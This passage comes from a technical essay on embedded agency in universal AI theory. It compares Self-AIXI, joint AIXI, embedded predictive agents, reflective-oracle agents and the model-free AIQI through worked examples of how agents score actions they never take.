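The agent can do so by first reading the mark and concluding that the note is genuine, then discarding the mark but keeping the conclusion. It no longer uses the fact that it isn't exploring, so both actions have a positive probability again and it can condition on either. With the earlier numbers, it averages 8 instead of 6 when it isn't exploring. An agent that doesn't know how to read the marks can try every possible reading and adopt the one with the highest expected payoff. All this requires accurate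 probabilities for a situation that includes the agent and its use of those same probabilities, a circularity that the oracle resolves.

In this what-if, the real agent takes the rejected note, but only when its random device chooses for it. This result is a good guide only if the note is worth the same however the agent came to take it. The method would fail at the bridge where a partner on the far side pays only for deliberate crossings.

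### An agent that predicts its own later actions

AIXI has no self-model and assumes that it will make the best later choices. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, described a variant called Self-AIXI that predicts those choices instead. It has one mixture of possible environments, which it updates on its percepts, and another mixture of policies it might be running, which it updates on its own actions. This second mixture is its self-model. It scores each action as follows:

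```
score[a] = expected reward if the agent takes a now
           and afterwards acts as its self-model predicts
```

Self-AIXI maximises only over the present action. It would score accepting Professor Procrastinate's invitation at 10p, where p is the probability its self-model gives to writing the review. But the agent makes every choice by comparing options, and the self-model learns from those choices, so the self-model can come to predict that the agent will compare its options tomorrow as well.

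Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two main conditions. First, the mixture of policies must include Self-AIXI's own policy. Second, the agent must be "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that it doesn't fall much further short of the best policy after an action it wouldn't take than after one it would. They conjecture that the second condition holds except in exotic cases. They also compared a computable approximation of Self-AIXI with one of AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

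Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the paper gives no example of a mixture that includes the agent's own policy, though reflective oracles can supply one. He also thinks that the off-policy condition nearly assumes the conclusion. In his counterexample, which he credits to a forum user called Diffractor, an agent on one island wants to reach another. It swims well, so it should jump in and swim, but it could also jump in and let itself sink.

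Suppose reaching the other island is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and drowning is worth −100. If the self-model assigns probability p to swimming after a jump, the expected value of jumping is 10p − 100(1 − p), which is above 0 only if p is more than about 0.91. An agent that gives itself a 90% chance of swimming therefore stays on the beach. If it jumped, it would swim, because once in the water it would compare 10 with −100. But it never jumps, so it never learns that it would swim.

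The supposed action can make things worse by changing what the agent believes about itself. Wyeth notes that the Self-AIXI paper is inconsistent about whether the self-model should update on the action under consideration, though it seems to intend this. Suppose the agent is 98% sure that it runs a careful policy, which jumps 1% of the time and always swims. Otherwise it runs a reckless policy, which jumps half the time and always sinks. Without the update, p is 0.98 and jumping scores 7.8. With the update, the agent treats the jump as evidence of recklessness:

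```
careful and jumps:    0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098
reckless and jumps:   0.02 × 0.50 = 0.0100
chance of swimming:   0.0098 / (0.0098 + 0.0100) = about 0.49
```

Jumping now scores about −46, so the agent stays. Self-AIXI's what-if contains only the action at the moment of choice, and then the agent as represented by its self-model. The self-model is least reliable after an action the agent never takes.

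### One model for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the rest of the world, so it learns nothing about a twin's choice from its own. A more direct way to put the agent into its world model is to treat its actions and percepts as a single sequence and learn to predict all of it. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter analyse an agent of this kind, joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Joint AIXI's world model is a mixture of possible worlds, each of which assigns a probability to every sequence of actions and percepts.

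Supposing an action shifts belief between these worlds in accordance with Bayes' rule:

```
new weight of a world = old weight × P(a in that world) / P(a in the whole mixture)
```

Weight shifts from worlds in which the agent was unlikely to take the action to worlds in which it was likely to take it. In the twin dilemma, for example, the agent might consider two worlds equally likely. In one, the twin cooperates, and the agent cooperates with probability 0.9. In the other, the twin defects, and the agent defects with probability 0.9.

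| Supposed action | New probability that the twin cooperates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |
| Defect | 0.1 | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 |

Joint AIXI cooperates. An agent that left the weights at one half would score cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, so it would defect. Shifting the weights is a form of evidential decision theory, so joint AIXI also faces the objection that it will avoid an action merely because the action is a bad sign.

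### A world that repeats the agent's actions

Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a simple environment. In the simplest one that Wyeth and Hutter consider, the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They show that for certain infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's model never learns this rule. The probability it assigns to the correct reward keeps falling short of 1 by more than some fixed amount, and the combined probability it assigns to all the rewards so far shrinks towards zero. AIXI's model doesn't have this problem because it takes the actions as given instead of predicting them.

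The failure is possible because some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to the correct reward, 0.1 to the wrong one, and 0.3 to no further output. Normalising the model means dividing each symbol's probability by the total for all symbols, so the correct reward gets 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised model learns every deterministic environment that it could face and that keeps producing percepts, whatever actions the agent takes. The probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but this is an open problem.

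They also describe a mixture in which only percepts, not actions, change the weights of the worlds. The mixture gives any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability AIXI's model gives that series, so it can't fail on the repeating environment in this way.

It is unclear how much the negative result matters for joint AIXI itself. No program can generate the harmful sequences. Joint AIXI isn't a program, so its own actions fall outside its mixture, and without a better guarantee about them, the proofs treat them as if an adversary had chosen them. Nobody has shown that joint AIXI would ever choose a harmful sequence. If it learned the rule, it would output 1 every time, which is very easy to predict, but nobody has shown that it would learn the rule.

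Both theorems also concern only the percept that follows the action the agent took. After choosing 1 for ten thousand rounds, an agent may predict its next reward perfectly and still have no record of what follows a 0. Its what-if for 0 comes from the worlds in the mixture that still allowed it to choose 0.

### Supposing a rejected action rules out the true universe

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop joint prediction into a general theory of agents that are part of their worlds. They call a joint description of an agent and its environment a *universe*. From a mixture of universes, the agent obtains two sets of predictions:

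```
self-model:          P( next action  | history )
environment model:   P( next percept | history, next action )
```

Meulemans and colleagues' ideal agent uses its environment model to plan all its future actions, and ignores its self-model while planning. A simpler agent optimises only its next action and uses the self-model to predict the later ones, as Self-AIXI does. Unlike Self-AIXI, both agents treat their own actions as evidence about the whole universe, including any other agents in it. Meulemans and colleagues prefer this to treating actions as interventions, partly because it allows similar agents to cooperate, and partly because today's large predictive models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions.

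They say such an agent acts as if its actions decided which universe it lives in. If every universe in the mixture is deterministic, supposing an action rules out every universe in which the agent does something else. The agent then prefers the action whose remaining universes are best.

Suppose the true universe contains program A, which takes the $5 on its present input. Taking the $10 has probability zero in that universe, so under this rule the what-if for the $10 multiplies the universe's weight by zero. This is the exclusion proof in terms of probabilities. The only universes left in the what-if are ones where a different program runs, the agent received a different input, or A's output didn't control the action. The what-if can contain complete, working agents, but not the real agent producing its real output.

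The what-if can still be accurate if some of the remaining universes have the same table and notes and differ only in what the agent does. The theory doesn't guarantee that any such universes remain, but it does require a *grain of uncertainty*, which means the mixture must give every possible history a positive probability, including histories with actions the agent would never take. Otherwise the environment model would again divide zero by zero. Meulemans and colleagues point out that adding a single universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

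A small example shows how little this can achieve. Suppose the mixture has two universes:

- With weight 0.999, the agent always takes the $5 and gets 5.
- With weight 0.001, the agent takes either note at random and gets 0, 1, 5 or 10 with equal probability.

If the agent supposes that it takes the $10, only the random universe is left, so the score is (0 + 1 + 5 + 10) / 4 = 4. If it supposes that it takes the $5, the score is almost exactly 5, so it takes the $5. This makes the first universe true, so the mixture had a grain of truth as well as a grain of uncertainty. The agent predicts what actually happens extremely well, but it never takes the $10, even if the note is genuine. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because after one $10 choice the agent would be certain that it lived in the random universe.

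A mixture of all computable universes would also include some in which the agent takes the $10 and gets 10, so the result depends on how much weight those have compared with stranger ones. The paper's convergence theorem allows for this. Under it, agents with a grain of truth come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each does what is best according to its own beliefs. Those beliefs have to match what happens, but what happens doesn't test beliefs about rejected actions.

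The theory does better in the twin dilemma. The agent gives more weight to universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. From the start, the mixture therefore favours universes in which similar agents act alike. The agent can in principle learn where the copies are, which someone building a causal graph by hand would have to know already. To give the agents a grain of truth about one another, Meulemans and colleagues use either reflective oracles or a predictor of their own design that the programs in the agent's mixture can query.

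### How much an agent should trust itself

Wyeth independently combined joint prediction with reflective oracles. His agent's mixture covers every sequence of actions and percepts that programs with the oracle can generate. The agent is such a program, so the mixture includes its own behaviour. The standard results about Bayesian learning therefore apply to it, and its actions need not be treated as an adversary's. The agent maximises over its next action only and predicts the rest.

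An agent that predicts its later actions can learn that they sometimes go wrong. Wyeth's example is a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering these rooms, because each time it plans to behave properly. Suppose a successful visit scores 10, a visit where the robot misbehaves scores −50, and the robot has misbehaved on a third of its visits. Wyeth's agent can learn to predict the misbehavior, so it values entering at 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × (−50) = −10 and stays out.

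Self-doubt protects the robot, but it also keeps the swimmer on the beach. Wyeth thinks some such trade-off may be unavoidable. He tried to show that enough self-trust solves the problem, using a theorem that an agent almost certain to follow its own decision rule will do almost as well as possible. He has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent can underestimate actions it doesn't take. He doubts the theorem is true as stated.

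Suppose the swimmer is 99% sure that it follows its decision rule. The rule keeps it on the beach. It assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that it is running a faulty program that jumps in and sinks. When it supposes that it jumps, it has to discard the 99%, because in those worlds it would have stayed. Only the faulty program is left, so it expects to drown. It would expect the same if it were 99.99% sure, because it discards the worlds where it follows its rule whenever it supposes an action the rule rejects.

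Wyeth's mixture gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so his agent can always calculate a score for an action, even after reading its own source code. He leaves open what happens when learning drives the self-model's probability for a rejected action very close to zero. The action's score then depends entirely on worlds that the agent has almost ruled out, and whoever performs the action in those worlds may be nothing like the agent.

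For agents with the oracle, the choice between using one mixture and keeping the self-model separate matters less than one might expect. Wyeth shows that the two approaches give every history the same probability up to a constant factor, so each kind of agent can learn what the other assumed. But the constant factor can be large and may take a lot of evidence to overcome, and the agent gets no evidence about what follows an action it never takes.

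### Predicting the reward directly

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, do without a world model. Their agent, AIQI, learns to predict the total reward it will receive for each action over a fixed number of future steps, with later rewards counting for less. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability chooses at random.

The agent learns from its own history, in which it labels past actions with the total reward that followed. If the total covers three days, the agent can't label Monday's action until it receives Wednesday's reward. AIQI therefore rotates among several predictors, each of which labels only actions far enough apart for the earlier totals to be complete.

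The circularity remains even without a world model, because the correct prediction for an action depends on what AIQI does next, which depends on its later predictions. Kim and Lee therefore also need a grain of truth, and again get one from reflective oracles. With it, they prove that AIQI eventually performs as close to the best possible as the designer wants, provided the exploration rate is low enough and the other parameters are set to match. For example, if performance is measured from 0 to 1 and each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, coming within 0.1 of the best requires exploring in at most one step in a thousand.

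Random exploration also repairs the proof about Self-AIXI. With it, Kim and Lee can show that Self-AIXI ends up close to the best performance without assuming that it is sensible off-policy. The swimmer shows why exploring helps. Suppose it chooses between its two actions at random 10% of the time. It will sometimes jump by accident, and once in the water it will swim 95% of the time, so jumping is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. It can learn this and start to jump on purpose. With 20% exploration, it would swim only 90% of the time, so jumping would be worth −1 and it would be right to stay on the beach.

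An agent may drown while learning this way and still satisfy the theorem, which compares it with the best policy from its current position onwards. After the agent drowns, no policy does any better. Catt and colleagues had avoided guarantees this strong for Self-AIXI, remarking that agents that meet such guarantees also die with certainty.

AIQI is more limited than AIXI when it learns from somebody else's history. Suppose its records come from a swimmer who always jumped in but then gave up half the time. The results of jumping averaged (10 − 100) / 2 = −45, so AIQI predicts −45 and stays on the beach. AIXI could learn from the same records that swimming works, and plan to jump and then swim. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even where another policy would learn to act optimally from the same history.

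AIQI's what-if for a rejected action is only a number, with no agent or world in it. But the number can summarise what happened when the real program took that action by chance and then carried on as itself. This can happen because AIQI explores, which makes its choices partly random, whereas the exclusion proof requires a deterministic agent. Every other agent here that scores a rejected action must rely on worlds in which something else took it, unless it also explores.

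The guarantee holds because Kim and Lee's environments respond only to the history and the action. The partner at the bridge also responds to how the agent produced the action, so AIQI couldn't learn the value of a deliberate crossing from its accidental ones.
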